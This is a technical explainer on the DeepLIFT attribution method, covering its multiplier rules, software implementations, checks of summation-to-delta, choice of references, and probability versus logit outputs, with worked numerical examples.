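In the same network, using the derivative can matter. With the input (1, 1) and the same reference, z₂ is 0 for both the input and the reference, so Δy / Δx is 0/0 at the second ReLU. The derivative is also undefined there, because the slope of a ReLU is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Captum uses 0 as the derivative at that point.

The output rises from 3 to 5 in this case, and the first ReLU has a multiplier of 1/2. If the second ReLU's multiplier is 0, x₁ and x₂ both score 1. If it is 1, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 2. The scores add up to 2 either way, so we can't use the total to decide which multiplier is better.

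Nearby inputs have the same problem. At (1.001, 1), z₂ is slightly positive, and the scores are close to 0 and 2. At (1, 1.001), z₂ is slightly negative, and both scores are close to 1. The Rescale rule's scores can jump between two almost identical inputs, even though the output hardly changes. The 2017 paper says that comparison with a reference avoids jumps caused by bias terms, but this jump occurs because the reference puts the ReLU exactly at its bend. This is common, since an all-zeros reference does the same to every ReLU in a network without biases.

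### Backpropagation with average slopes

In the worked example, the weights are used as they are in a gradient, and only the numbers at the ReLUs differ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) formalize this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They write the gradient of an output with respect to a feature as a sum over all the paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of the nonlinearities along it. They then replace each derivative f′(z) with another function g(z).

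For DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, the replacement is

g = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

where z and z⁰ are the nonlinearity's input on the actual input and on the reference. Multiplying the resulting modified gradient by the feature's change gives exactly DeepLIFT's score. The proof is short. The chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, so it is enough to compare single operations. A weighted sum has its weights as derivatives and as multipliers, and at a one-input nonlinearity, g is the Rescale multiplier by definition.

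The function g is the average slope of the nonlinearity between the reference and actual values of its input. In the worked example, z₁ rises from −1 to 2. The ReLU is flat for the first third of this range and has a slope of 1 for the rest, so its average slope is 2/3. DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network.

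DeepLIFT's backward pass adds up the contributions of all paths at each neuron, as ordinary backpropagation does, so it can compute the scores without listing each path. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, every feature can have a million paths to the output.

#### Rebuilding the network or overriding its gradients

The reformulation made DeepLIFT much easier to implement. The original software, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, needs a copy of the network built from the software's own layers, each of which contains the rules for its multipliers. It can convert models from the Keras library automatically, but users of other libraries have to rebuild their models themselves. Its documentation recommends checking that the copy gives the same predictions as the original. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes an R package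 that also rebuilds the model. The package converts models from three R libraries automatically and accepts other models as a list of layers.

The alternative is to keep the network and change only its backward pass. Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch can differentiate each operation and let users override the derivative. Ancona and colleagues print a five-line TensorFlow function that does this for LRP by multiplying the incoming gradient by the ratio of a nonlinearity's output to its input. DeepLIFT instead uses the changes in these two values from their reference values, so the software also needs the reference values.

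Captum solves this by putting the input and the reference in one batch, so the network processes both in a single run. It stores the inputs and outputs of each nonlinearity. During the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient arriving at each nonlinearity by the change in output divided by the change in input. When the pass reaches the features, it multiplies the result by the input minus the reference. PyTorch's ordinary gradient computation handles the rest, including weights and biases.

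DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues, and the SHAP library's version of DeepSHAP also override gradients. This lets them handle more types of networks than the original software. According to Kundaje Lab, both give the same results as the Rescale rule for weighted sums, convolutions and one-input nonlinearities. Neither they nor Captum offer the RevealCancel rule, which needs separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts of a change, while an ordinary backward pass carries only one number per neuron.

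## Operations that break the sum, and how software checks it

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, and the Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with a single input. Many networks also multiply two values that both depend on the input, take the maximum of several values, or divide one by another. Software that overrides the gradient only at single-input nonlinearities uses the ordinary gradient as the multiplier for these other operations. This multiplier is usually wrong, so the scores no longer add up to the output's difference-from-reference.

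### Products and gates

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0), both factors rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the value of the other factor, here 2. Each factor therefore gets a contribution of 2 × 2 = 4, which the Rescale rule passes on in full to x₁ or x₂. The scores add up to 8, twice the actual change in the output.

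A little algebra shows where the extra 4 comes from. If the factors are a and b, with reference values a⁰ and b⁰, the product changes by

Δ(ab) = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The ordinary gradient at the actual input gives

bΔa + aΔb = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + 2ΔaΔb

The gradient counts the joint term ΔaΔb twice, once for each factor. If only one factor changes, as when multiplying by a fixed weight, the joint term is zero and the total is correct.

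In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues had already given a rule for products. Each factor's multiplier is the other factor's reference value plus half its change:

m(a, ab) = b⁰ + Δb/2 and m(b, ab) = a⁰ + Δa/2

In the example, both multipliers are 1, so the contributions are 2 and 2, which sum to 4. The preprint calls these multipliers "viable choices", and others would also work. For example, assigning the whole joint term to a would give contributions of 4 and 0, which also sum to 4.

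Products are central to long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory. At each word, the network multiplies the old memory and the new information by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each it keeps. The gates are sigmoid outputs. Both they and the values they multiply depend on the text, so both factors usually change when the text does. The preprint mentions such gates as a reason to use DeepLIFT, because a sigmoid has almost no gradient when its output is near 0 or 1. Its experiments did not include a recurrent network.

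Ancona and colleagues tested an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They removed random sets of features from each input and measured how well the sum of the removed features' scores correlated with the change in the output. DeepLIFT's results were very close to those of integrated gradients on the networks without products but diverged from them on the LSTM, and they advise against this version of DeepLIFT for networks with such products. The test used partial sums and did not measure the gap in the full sum, so the evidence for that gap is the algebraic example. The result is also not evidence against DeepLIFT with a product rule, because the tested version passed ordinary gradients through the gates' products.

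Captum now has a rule for products that gives the same multipliers as the 2016 preprint, but it still can't handle PyTorch's built-in LSTM properly because it has no access to the sigmoids and other steps inside. Its documentation suggests building a custom LSTM instead. A custom LSTM can also cause problems, because it repeats the same steps for every word, and Captum can stop with an error if a network uses one nonlinearity module more than once. Calling the sigmoid as a function avoids this error, because Captum then stores the values of each call separately.

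### Max-pooling

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each window of activations. In a DNA network, it might pass on a motif detector's strongest match within 50 positions. The ordinary gradient is 1 for the position with the largest value and 0 for the others. This gives the correct total if that position is the same for the reference and the actual input, but Koenen and Wright note that it generally differs.

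Suppose a window contains the values 3 and 1 on the reference input and 2 and 5 on the actual input. The maximum rises by 2, from 3 to 5. The second position holds the maximum on the actual input, and its value rises by 4, from 1 to 5. With a multiplier of 1, its contribution is 4, although the maximum changed by only 2.

The 2016 preprint corrects this by giving the winner the multiplier Δy/Δx, where Δy is the change in the maximum and Δx is the winner's own change. Here that is 2/4, so the contribution is 2. But the rule divides by zero if the winner has not changed. If the values go from (3, 1) to (0, 1), the maximum falls from 3 to 1, but the winner's value is 1 both times. The whole fall came from the first position, which no longer wins. The rule also assumes a single winner, so if two positions tie, each gets the full change unless the software picks one.

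To avoid the division by zero, Captum assigns any rise in the maximum entirely to the position with the largest value on the actual input, and any fall entirely to the position with the largest value on the reference. In both cases, that position's value changes in the same direction as the maximum and by at least as much, so its change can't be zero. For the values above, the first position gets the whole contribution of −2.

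The R package innsight offers another workaround, off by default, that treats max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. Its documentation, *Deep learning important features (DeepLift)*, warns that max-pooling violates summation-to-delta when the input and the reference have their maximum at different positions. Averaging spreads the contribution over the window, but it doesn't guarantee the total. If both positions in the first example get a multiplier of 1/2, as they would in an average, their contributions are −0.5 and 2, which add up to 1.5.

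The preprint also gives a rule for neurons that output the largest of several weighted sums. The rule credits each weighted sum for the part of the straight line from the reference to the actual input on which that sum is the largest. A plain maximum is a special case. In the first example, the first value is larger for 40% of the line and the second for the remaining 60%, so their multipliers are 0.4 and 0.6.

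Captum has yet another rule for code that takes the maximum of two tensors (arrays of numbers) directly, without a pooling layer. It switches the two values from reference to actual in both possible orders and averages the effects. All these rules can be compared on the change from (3, 1) to (2, 5), for which the correct total is 2:

| Rule | First position | Second position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
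| Ordinary gradient | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2016 rule for maxima | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Captum, max-pooling layer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average-pooling multipliers | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2016 rule along the straight line | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Captum, maximum of two tensors | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In Captum, a feature's score can depend on whether the programmer wrote a maximum as a pooling layer or as a function of two tensors.

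The ordinary gradient is still correct if every position in the window has the same value on the reference, because the change at the position with the largest value on the actual input then equals the change in the maximum. An all-zeros reference meets this condition at the first pooling layer of a convolutional network, apart from the edges, because the filter computes the same value everywhere. A reference made by shuffling the letters of a DNA sequence does not meet it, so software can pass a check with one reference and fail it with another.

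### Attention and normalization in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain several operations that need their own rules. In an attention layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each word, each a list of numbers. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get scores, then turns these into weights with a softmax. It then multiplies the weights by the values and adds up the results. The queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so both factors in each multiplication can change when the input does.

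If a single-number query goes from 1 to 3 and a single-number key goes from 0 to 2, their product rises from 0 to 6, but ordinary gradients give 4 + 6 = 10. Captum multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's reference and actual values, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. This is another form of the 2016 product rule. Captum applies it to whole matrices of queries and keys.

Each softmax weight depends on every score, so the Rescale rule does not cover softmax. When a model calls softmax as a function, Captum breaks it into exponentials, a sum and a division. Captum has rules for exponentials and divisions, and the sum is already linear.

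One step in this breakdown can still lose part of the total. To avoid overflow, software subtracts the largest score from all the scores before computing the exponentials, which does not affect the weights. Captum assigns the change in each shifted score to the original score at the same position. Suppose two scores go from (0, 0) to (0, 2), so the first weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. The first shifted score goes from 0 to −2 even though the original does not change, and the second stays at 0 even though the original rises by 2. Working through Captum's formulas by hand gives both original scores a contribution of 0, although the weight changes by −0.38. This can happen when the largest score changes and another stays exactly the same, as it may in the first attention layer if some words are identical in the input and the reference.

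Layer normalization subtracts the mean of one word's activations from each activation and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the input, so the operation is not linear. With only two numbers, the result is always 1 for the larger and −1 for the smaller, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. If the activations change from (0, 2) to (4, 0), the first output rises from −1 to 1. But the ordinary gradient at (4, 0) is zero, because a slight change to either number leaves the first one larger. Contributions computed from that gradient therefore add up to 0 instead of 2. Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, doesn't have this problem after training, because it then uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training data.

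In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) made an early attempt to apply DeepLIFT to a transformer. They studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention units each, after training it to find answers to questions in a paragraph. PyTorch did not let them override the gradients of BERT's more complex modules, so they rewrote DeepLIFT's backward pass. They also changed the order of the computation to save memory. In their example, they use the scores to explain why the model answered "late 1990s" when asked when Beyoncé became popular. They interpret the scores as a shift of attention from separators and punctuation in the early layers to the answer in the last. But they don't state their rules for the products or the softmax, or report whether the scores satisfied summation-to-delta.

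Captum's code as of June 2026 covers much more of a transformer, but how much depends on how the programmer wrote the model. The code has rules for squares, reciprocal square roots, products and divisions, so it can handle a normalization written out in those steps. It has no rule for PyTorch's built-in layer normalization or for the fused function that computes a whole attention layer at once, so both get ordinary gradients. Two models with the same weights and outputs can therefore have different DeepLIFT scores, and the scores may add up to the change in output for only one of them.

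### How software measures the gap

The most direct check is to add up the scores, subtract the output's difference-from-reference and see how much is left. Many packages call this remainder the convergence delta. The name is misleading, since DeepLIFT does not approach its answer in repeated steps, and this delta is an error, not a neuron's difference-from-reference. Packages differ in whether they run the check by default, and in what they do with the result:

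| Package | Comparison | When the user sees it | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | Sum of scores against the output minus the average output on the references | The check is on by default | None given in its documentation |
| Captum | Each input against each reference | Only on request | None |
| tangermeme | Each input against each reference | Warning if the gap is too large; values on request | Rough guidance for CPUs and GPUs |
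| innsight | Sum of scores against the total they should match | Both numbers appear on the plot | None on the plot; its own tests have one |

SHAP averages scores over a set of reference inputs, which it calls background samples. According to the documentation, 100 samples give a good estimate of the average output and 1,000 give a very good one. The check on the sum can't show whether the set is large or representative enough, because it uses the average output over the same samples.

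SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* explains a classifier of handwritten digits that has two max-pooling layers and a final softmax. The example uses 100 background images and runs to the end with the default settings, which include the summation check, so a network with these operations can pass.

When the check fails, users can turn it off, which lets the program continue but doesn't correct the scores. One GitHub issue describes tests that failed because of a suspected bug in SHAP. The programmers switched off the check "for now", with a warning that the resulting values might be inaccurate.

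Captum returns the gap only if the user asks for it, and the user must decide whether it is acceptable. For scores averaged over several references, it returns a separate gap for each pair of input and reference, because errors of +1 and −1 would cancel in a single averaged gap. Captum guarantees the comparison only for its standard scoring formula, so users who replace that formula need a different check.

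tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* gives typical sizes for these gaps, using a network that reads 2,000 DNA letters and predicts, among other things, where the protein JunD binds. With 20 shuffled sequences as references, the gaps were between about 0.0000002 and 0.0000012 on a CPU, and between about 0.00002 and 0.0005 on a GPU. The tutorial recommends judging a gap relative to the predictions. A gap of 0.0001 is probably harmless if the predictions are above 0.1, but a gap of 0.00001 is more worrying if the predictions are also around 0.00001.

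The tutorial then switches off the Rescale rule for ReLUs, so they get their ordinary gradients. The gaps jump to between 1.8 and 12.1, and tangermeme prints a warning. The same can happen with any nonlinearity missing from tangermeme's list, because the software treats unlisted operations as linear. It still returns a score for every letter, so the warning may be the only sign that something is wrong.

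The innsight package prints the sum and its target together on its plots. Koenen and Wright show this for a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For one cold day, the model predicted 2,994 rentals, and both the sum and its target were −0.1416, or 1,416 bicycles below the average prediction for the references. That puts the average at 4,410, but the paper also gives it as 4,504. The package uses at most 100 randomly chosen references by default, which may explain the difference. The sum still matches its target to four decimal places because both depend on the same references.

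The package's developers also test the sum automatically. A version of their test file, *test DeepSHAP* (2023), requires the average squared gap to be below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical gap of less than 0.0001. Because the threshold applies to an average, an outlier can still pass. With ten inputs and three outputs, a single gap of 0.0005 would pass if the other 29 were zero.

### Interpreting the result of a check

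A large gap means that the scores omit part of the output's change or count part of it more than once. The cause is often an operation without a suitable rule. The model may also still be in training mode, where dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero, so even two runs on the same input can give different outputs. SHAP's documentation warns that the model must be out of training mode for explanations, and tangermeme's tutorial says that the algorithm will not work with dropout turned on.

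The tutorial suggests running a few examples on a CPU to distinguish rounding errors from missing rules. If the gap shrinks from 0.0003 to 0.000001, the likely cause is the GPU's limited numerical precision. If a gap of 2 remains at 2, the software is probably handling an operation incorrectly.

A user can't tell from the gap alone which operation caused it, but checking summation-to-delta layer by layer can help find it. The user can score the neurons of a layer near the output and check their sum, then move back one layer at a time. If the sum is correct for one layer and wrong for the layer before it, the fault is between them. This works for transformers too, as long as each set of neurons includes the connections that skip layers.

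A small gap confirms the total for one input and one reference, but it doesn't show that the software has a correct rule for every operation. A product handled with ordinary gradients passes the check whenever only one factor differs between the input and the reference, and a max-pooling layer passes whenever the maximum is at the same position in both. Errors from several operations can also cancel. Testing a varied set of inputs and references makes these false passes less likely, but it can't reveal a faulty split between features that leaves the total unchanged.

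## Choosing the reference and the output to be explained

The user chooses a reference and an output before DeepLIFT applies its rules. These choices determine Δt, the difference in output that the scores must add up to. The scores can therefore add up correctly even if the user didn't mean to make that comparison.

### The same applicant against a different driver

Compared with the driver (10, 0, 2), the insurance applicant paid $120 more, and the scores were 80, 100 and −60. Suppose the insurer instead uses a reference driver with the values (20, 1, 4). That driver pays 100 + 160 + 50 − 120 = $190. The applicant still pays $240, so only $50 is left to explain:

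| Feature | Reference | Applicant | Change | Dollars per unit | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Claims | 1 | 2 | +1 | 50 | 50 |
| Years as a customer | 4 | 4 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 50 |

Distance still adds $160 to the applicant's premium, but it adds the same amount to the reference driver's. A feature equal to its reference value always scores zero, however much the network depends on it. A zero can also mean that the network ignores the feature, so the user has to compare the applicant's input with the reference to tell these cases apart.

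Some users rely on the fact that letters score zero where the reference matches the input. tangermeme's tutorial puts two copies of a motif into a sequence of 2,000 letters and builds references by shuffling only about 25 letters around one copy. Every letter outside that stretch scores zero, and the scores inside it add up to the extra activity that the stretch brings to an otherwise unchanged sequence. In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, the researchers copied masked stretches of the input unchanged into all ten references so that those stretches would score zero.

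### References for images, text and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they chose a blank image as the reference. Every pixel outside the strokes then equals its reference value and can't receive credit. The scores therefore can't show whether the network used the gaps on the left side of a 3, which distinguish it from an 8.

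A black reference image causes a similar problem with photographs. The fur of a black cat scores zero against it, even if the network recognizes the cat by its fur. Sarpong and Commey warn that a zero reference confuses "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". The average image of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, is a uniform gray, so using it as the reference gives zero scores to pixels of that gray instead of black ones. A blurred copy of the input keeps the rough layout and colors, so the scores mostly explain the detail that blurring removes. An all-zero input can also represent a color other than black, because many image networks receive pixels with the average color already subtracted. In *MambaLIFT*, for example, it represents the average color.

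Language models convert each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of zeros as the reference. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. For a translation network, they zeroed every embedding except those of the sentence's start and end markers.

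*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues against using zeros as the reference for models that write text one word at a time, because these models never learned to read a zero embedding as missing information. Its own model was trained to fill in hidden words, so the paper uses the hidden-word marker as the reference. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tested four references on a text classifier. The results were similar overall, but zeros did consistently better than the hidden-word marker in one comparison. The two papers used different models, so both choices may be right.

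Some systems have no obvious neutral state. For weather and climate models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists the average conditions for the day, a reference forecast and another member of a forecast ensemble as possible references. The choice of reference determines which difference in output the contribution scores explain.

For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used two kinds of reference. One gives every position the background frequencies of the letters, which in their simulated data were 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. No real letter equals this mixture, so no position automatically scores zero. The other is a shuffled copy of the sequence being explained. tangermeme's default is a dinucleotide shuffle, which breaks up motifs but keeps the number of each pair of neighboring letters. If a network's output depends on GC content as well as motifs, the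 effect of GC content is present in the outputs for both the sequence and its shuffled copy. It largely cancels in their difference, so the scores mostly reflect the order of the letters.

### References with an output near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a near-zero output and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. A near-zero output isn't enough because a very small, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope could make its score for "elephant" zero. If that picture were the reference, the contribution scores for a picture of a real elephant would partly reflect features of the microscope picture.

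The premium formula shows another limit. A driver who covers no distance, has no claims and has been a customer for three years and four months pays $0. With this driver as the reference, the applicant's scores are 160, 100 and −20, which add up to the full $240, but they compare the applicant with someone who doesn't drive.

The advice also depends on which output the user explains. A probability near zero means the network predicts the class is absent, but in a yes-or-no classifier a logit of zero means a probability of 0.5. With a softmax, a logit of zero has no fixed meaning, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. tangermeme's advice for DNA is to use a biologically plausible reference sequence that the model does not predict to have the activity in question, with no requirement that the output be zero.

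### Averaging over several references

When there are several references, the software computes a set of scores for each and averages them. Each set adds up to the output minus that reference's output. With K references whose outputs are t⁰₁ to t⁰_K, the averaged scores C̄ᵢ therefore satisfy

Σᵢ C̄ᵢ = t − (t⁰₁ + … + t⁰_K) / K

The averaged scores add up to the output minus the mean reference output. For the two reference drivers (10, 0, 2) and (20, 1, 4), the applicant's averaged scores are 40, 75 and −30. They add up to 85, which is the applicant's premium of $240 minus the mean reference premium of $155.

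Lelièvre and Chen derive the same result for references drawn at random from the dataset. They needed such references for their brain scans because activity in a resting brain is rarely flat at zero, so an all-zero scan would not be neutral. They averaged over 32 random references.

Averaging the references and computing one set of scores can give a different total from computing scores for each reference and averaging those. For a single ReLU with an input of 3 and references of −2 and 2, the output rises by 3 from the first reference and by 1 from the second, which averages to 2. The average reference is 0, and the output rises by 3 from there. For the same reason, a background-frequency reference can give different scores from a set of shuffled sequences with the same frequencies.

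One shuffled reference is usually too few. In tangermeme's example with two copies of a motif, several letters of one copy score zero because the single reference happens to have the same letters there. As the number of references increases to 2, 5, 20 and 50, the scores of the two copies become more alike, with each increase making less difference. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used 20 shuffled references per sequence, and *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* used 100.

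Outside genomics, the references often come from the training data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applied DeepSHAP to a model that detects depression from brain waves, with 40 randomly chosen training samples as references. According to the paper, smaller sets may give unstable scores, and the results may still depend on which samples are in the set. When comparing the scores for two outputs of one network, it is best to use the same references for both. Otherwise, as tangermeme's tutorial notes, part of the difference comes from the shuffling used to make references in genomics.

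### One letter, four numbers

The four numbers that encode a DNA letter can't change independently. If the input has a C where the reference has a G, the number for C rises from 0 to 1 and the number for G falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT scores the two changes separately, although together they are one substitution.

For the neuron with weights of 5, 6, 5 and 4 for A, C, G and T, replacing the reference G with C gives the C a score of 6 and the missing G a score of −5. The position's total is 1, which is the change in the neuron's activation. But plots of DNA scores usually show only the letter that is present. Showing the 6 and dropping the −5 would overstate the effect of the substitution, and the displayed scores would no longer add up to the change in activation.

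Genomics packages solve this by giving the whole total to the letter that is present. For each of the four letters, they first compute a hypothetical score, which is the letter's multiplier minus the multiplier of the reference letter. They then keep only the score of the actual letter:

| | A | C | G | T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | |
| Change from the reference | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | |
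| Uncorrected score | 0 | 6 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Hypothetical score | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Final score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

tangermeme makes this correction automatically, and its tutorial says that other implementations usually don't. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* used a version of SHAP's code that Shrikumar had modified, and multiplied the hypothetical scores by the sequence's ones and zeros.

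The correction also removes an arbitrary difference between equivalent neurons. The neuron with weights of 0, 1, 0 and −1 and a bias of 5 has the same activation as the other neuron for every letter. Its uncorrected score for the C is 1, compared with 6 for the other neuron, but both have a corrected score of 1.

With an all-zeros reference, only the number for the letter present differs from the reference, so keeping only that letter's score loses nothing. But the two neurons still give different scores for the same letter. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* used this reference and interpreted it as a sequence of unknown letters, which geneticists write as N.

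The hypothetical scores of absent letters require more caution because they use multipliers computed for the actual sequence. In a nonlinear network, those multipliers could change if the letter changed. A hypothetical score of −1 for T therefore estimates what a T would contribute, without running the network on the changed sequence.

### How much the reference matters

Most recent tests measure how well the scores identify important pixels, not how far individual scores move when the reference changes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, a quality measure on which higher is better. DiffID was 0.156 with an all-zeros reference, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing the reference nearly doubled it. The paper's own variant of the method varied much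 less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

The effect of the reference may depend on the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve references and found no consistent pattern across networks. Replacing zeros with random colors changed a stability measure from 1.60 to 1.47 on one network and from 1.07 to 89.6 on another.

It is hard to find the best reference by testing the scores it produces. A common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and records how quickly the output falls, but deleting a pixel means giving it another value, which acts as a second reference. In the premium formula, replacing the applicant's distance with 10 lowers the premium by $80, and replacing it with 20 changes nothing. These changes match the scores for distance against the two reference drivers, so each reference does best when the test uses its own values.

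*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a related result for linear models. If the test replaces pixels with zeros, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the best possible methods, but if it uses random noise, other methods do better. The genetics review *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) finds no consensus on how to choose a reference, and tangermeme's tutorial attributes this partly to the lack of a clear way to evaluate references. Until there is a clear way, the safest approach is to try several references that fit the question and trust the conclusions that hold for all of them.

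### From many outputs to one number

The network in *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* predicts the traces that bound proteins leave on DNA, at every position and at several scales. DeepLIFT needs a single number to explain, so the researchers summed these predictions in one of two ways. To study a particular trace, they summed over the positions and scales where it appeared. For the whole genome, they summed over each active region. A DNA letter that matters for the first sum can have little effect on the second.

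*Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* instead used the largest value that the network predicted along the sequence as the output. The scores then explain the difference in the height of the highest peak between the input and the reference. That peak may be in a different place in each, so the software needs a suitable rule for the maximum.

### Probability or logit

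A classifier's user can explain either the final probability or the logit before it. Suppose the output is sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) and the reference is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. The output can't rise above 1, so the scores can never add up to more than 0.5:

| Input | Logit | Probability | Scores for the probability | Scores for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 50 | about 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
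| (100, 0) | 100 | about 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | about 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

From the first row to the last, x₁'s contribution to the logit doubles, but its score for the probability falls by half. Shrikumar and colleagues compare these two rows in their 2017 paper. They give the output for (100, 100) as close to 0, but this must be a misprint, since the output is close to 1 and the two scores of 0.25 would otherwise have the wrong sum. In the 2016 preprint, they compare the last two rows, where only x₂ changes. x₂ is redundant, but it receives half of the score that x₁ had.

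Their remedy is to explain the logit. With the Rescale rule, a final sigmoid multiplies all the scores for one prediction by the same factor, which is 0.5/200 for the input (100, 100), so the features' ranking and percentage shares are the same for the logit and the probability. The choice matters when users compare scores across predictions, as biologists do when they collect high-scoring motifs from thousands of sequences. If they used probabilities, a motif could score low just because other motifs had pushed the probability close to 1.

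Logit scores do not measure changes in probability. Raising the logit from 0 to 5 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.993, and raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007, but the scores add up to 5 in both cases. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a contribution of 0.69 corresponds to a doubling of the odds. Someone who needs to explain a change of 20 percentage points in a predicted risk should explain the probability.

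### The correction for softmax

With several classes, a feature can raise every logit by the same amount. The softmax then gives the same probabilities as before, so the feature hasn't helped any class, but it still has a positive score for each logit. To correct this, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

C′(class c) = C(class c) − [C(class 1) + … + C(class n)] / n

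Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes has logits of 0 for all three on the reference, and two features change them as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, score for the logit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Feature 2, score for the logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in the logit | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Feature 1, corrected score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2, corrected score | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total of the corrected scores | 1 | 0 | −1 |

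The corrected scores now add up to the change in the class's logit minus the mean change over all the classes. For "cat", this is 5 − 4 = 1. In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues make an equivalent correction before computing any scores, by subtracting the mean over the classes from each neuron's weights in the last layer.

A corrected score still doesn't show whether a class became more probable. The total for "dog" is 0, but its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.24, because "cat" gains more probability than "fox" loses. Even the sign can be misleading: if the three logits change by 1, 2 and −6, the first class has a corrected total of +2, although its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.27. The mean weights every class equally, so one very unlikely class can lower it a lot.

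To see why a network chose one class over another, users can subtract the second class's scores from the first's. Subtracting the mean score across classes beforehand does not change the result, because the mean cancels. The differences add up to the change in the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "cat" against "dog", the total is 1, so the ratio rises from 1 to about 2.7.

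## How gradient-based attributions compare

DeepLIFT is one way to divide an output's difference-from-reference among the features. Several other methods start from the ordinary gradient, which software can compute for almost any network without special rules. But a gradient describes how the output behaves at a single point, not the whole change from the reference to the input that summation-to-delta concerns.

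### A small change and the whole change

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from the amounts put into two investments:

capital = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the predicted capital is $115,000.

| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
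| Gradient, in dollars of capital per dollar invested | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution, with investing nothing as the reference | $105,000 | $10,000 |

The gradient shows where the next dollar would earn the most, which is in the second investment. The contributions show where the predicted capital comes from, which is mostly the first. The two rankings are opposite, and both are right. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but 10 × 1,000 is 10,000, and only that figure brings the total to $115,000.)

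Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global. Local attributions are useful for deciding how to change an input, for example to find the smallest change that makes a classifier fail. Early saliency maps are local. They show the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, so they do not show whether a pixel raises or lowers the output.

The paper adds that local and global attributions converge only when the model is linear. However, the investment model is linear, and its local and global attributions still rank the features differently. Linearity guarantees that multiplying each gradient by the feature's change gives the exact contribution. In a nonlinear network, the slope at the input can be very different from the slopes between the reference and the input, so this product can be inaccurate.

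### Saturation and thresholds

Shrikumar and colleagues use two small examples in their 2017 paper to show how it goes wrong. The first is a network that saturates, meaning that its output stops responding once the inputs are large enough:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as i₁ + i₂ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At the input (1, 1), both gradients are zero, so gradient × input gives both features a score of zero. Yet the output is 1 higher than at the reference (0, 0), and only these two features have changed.

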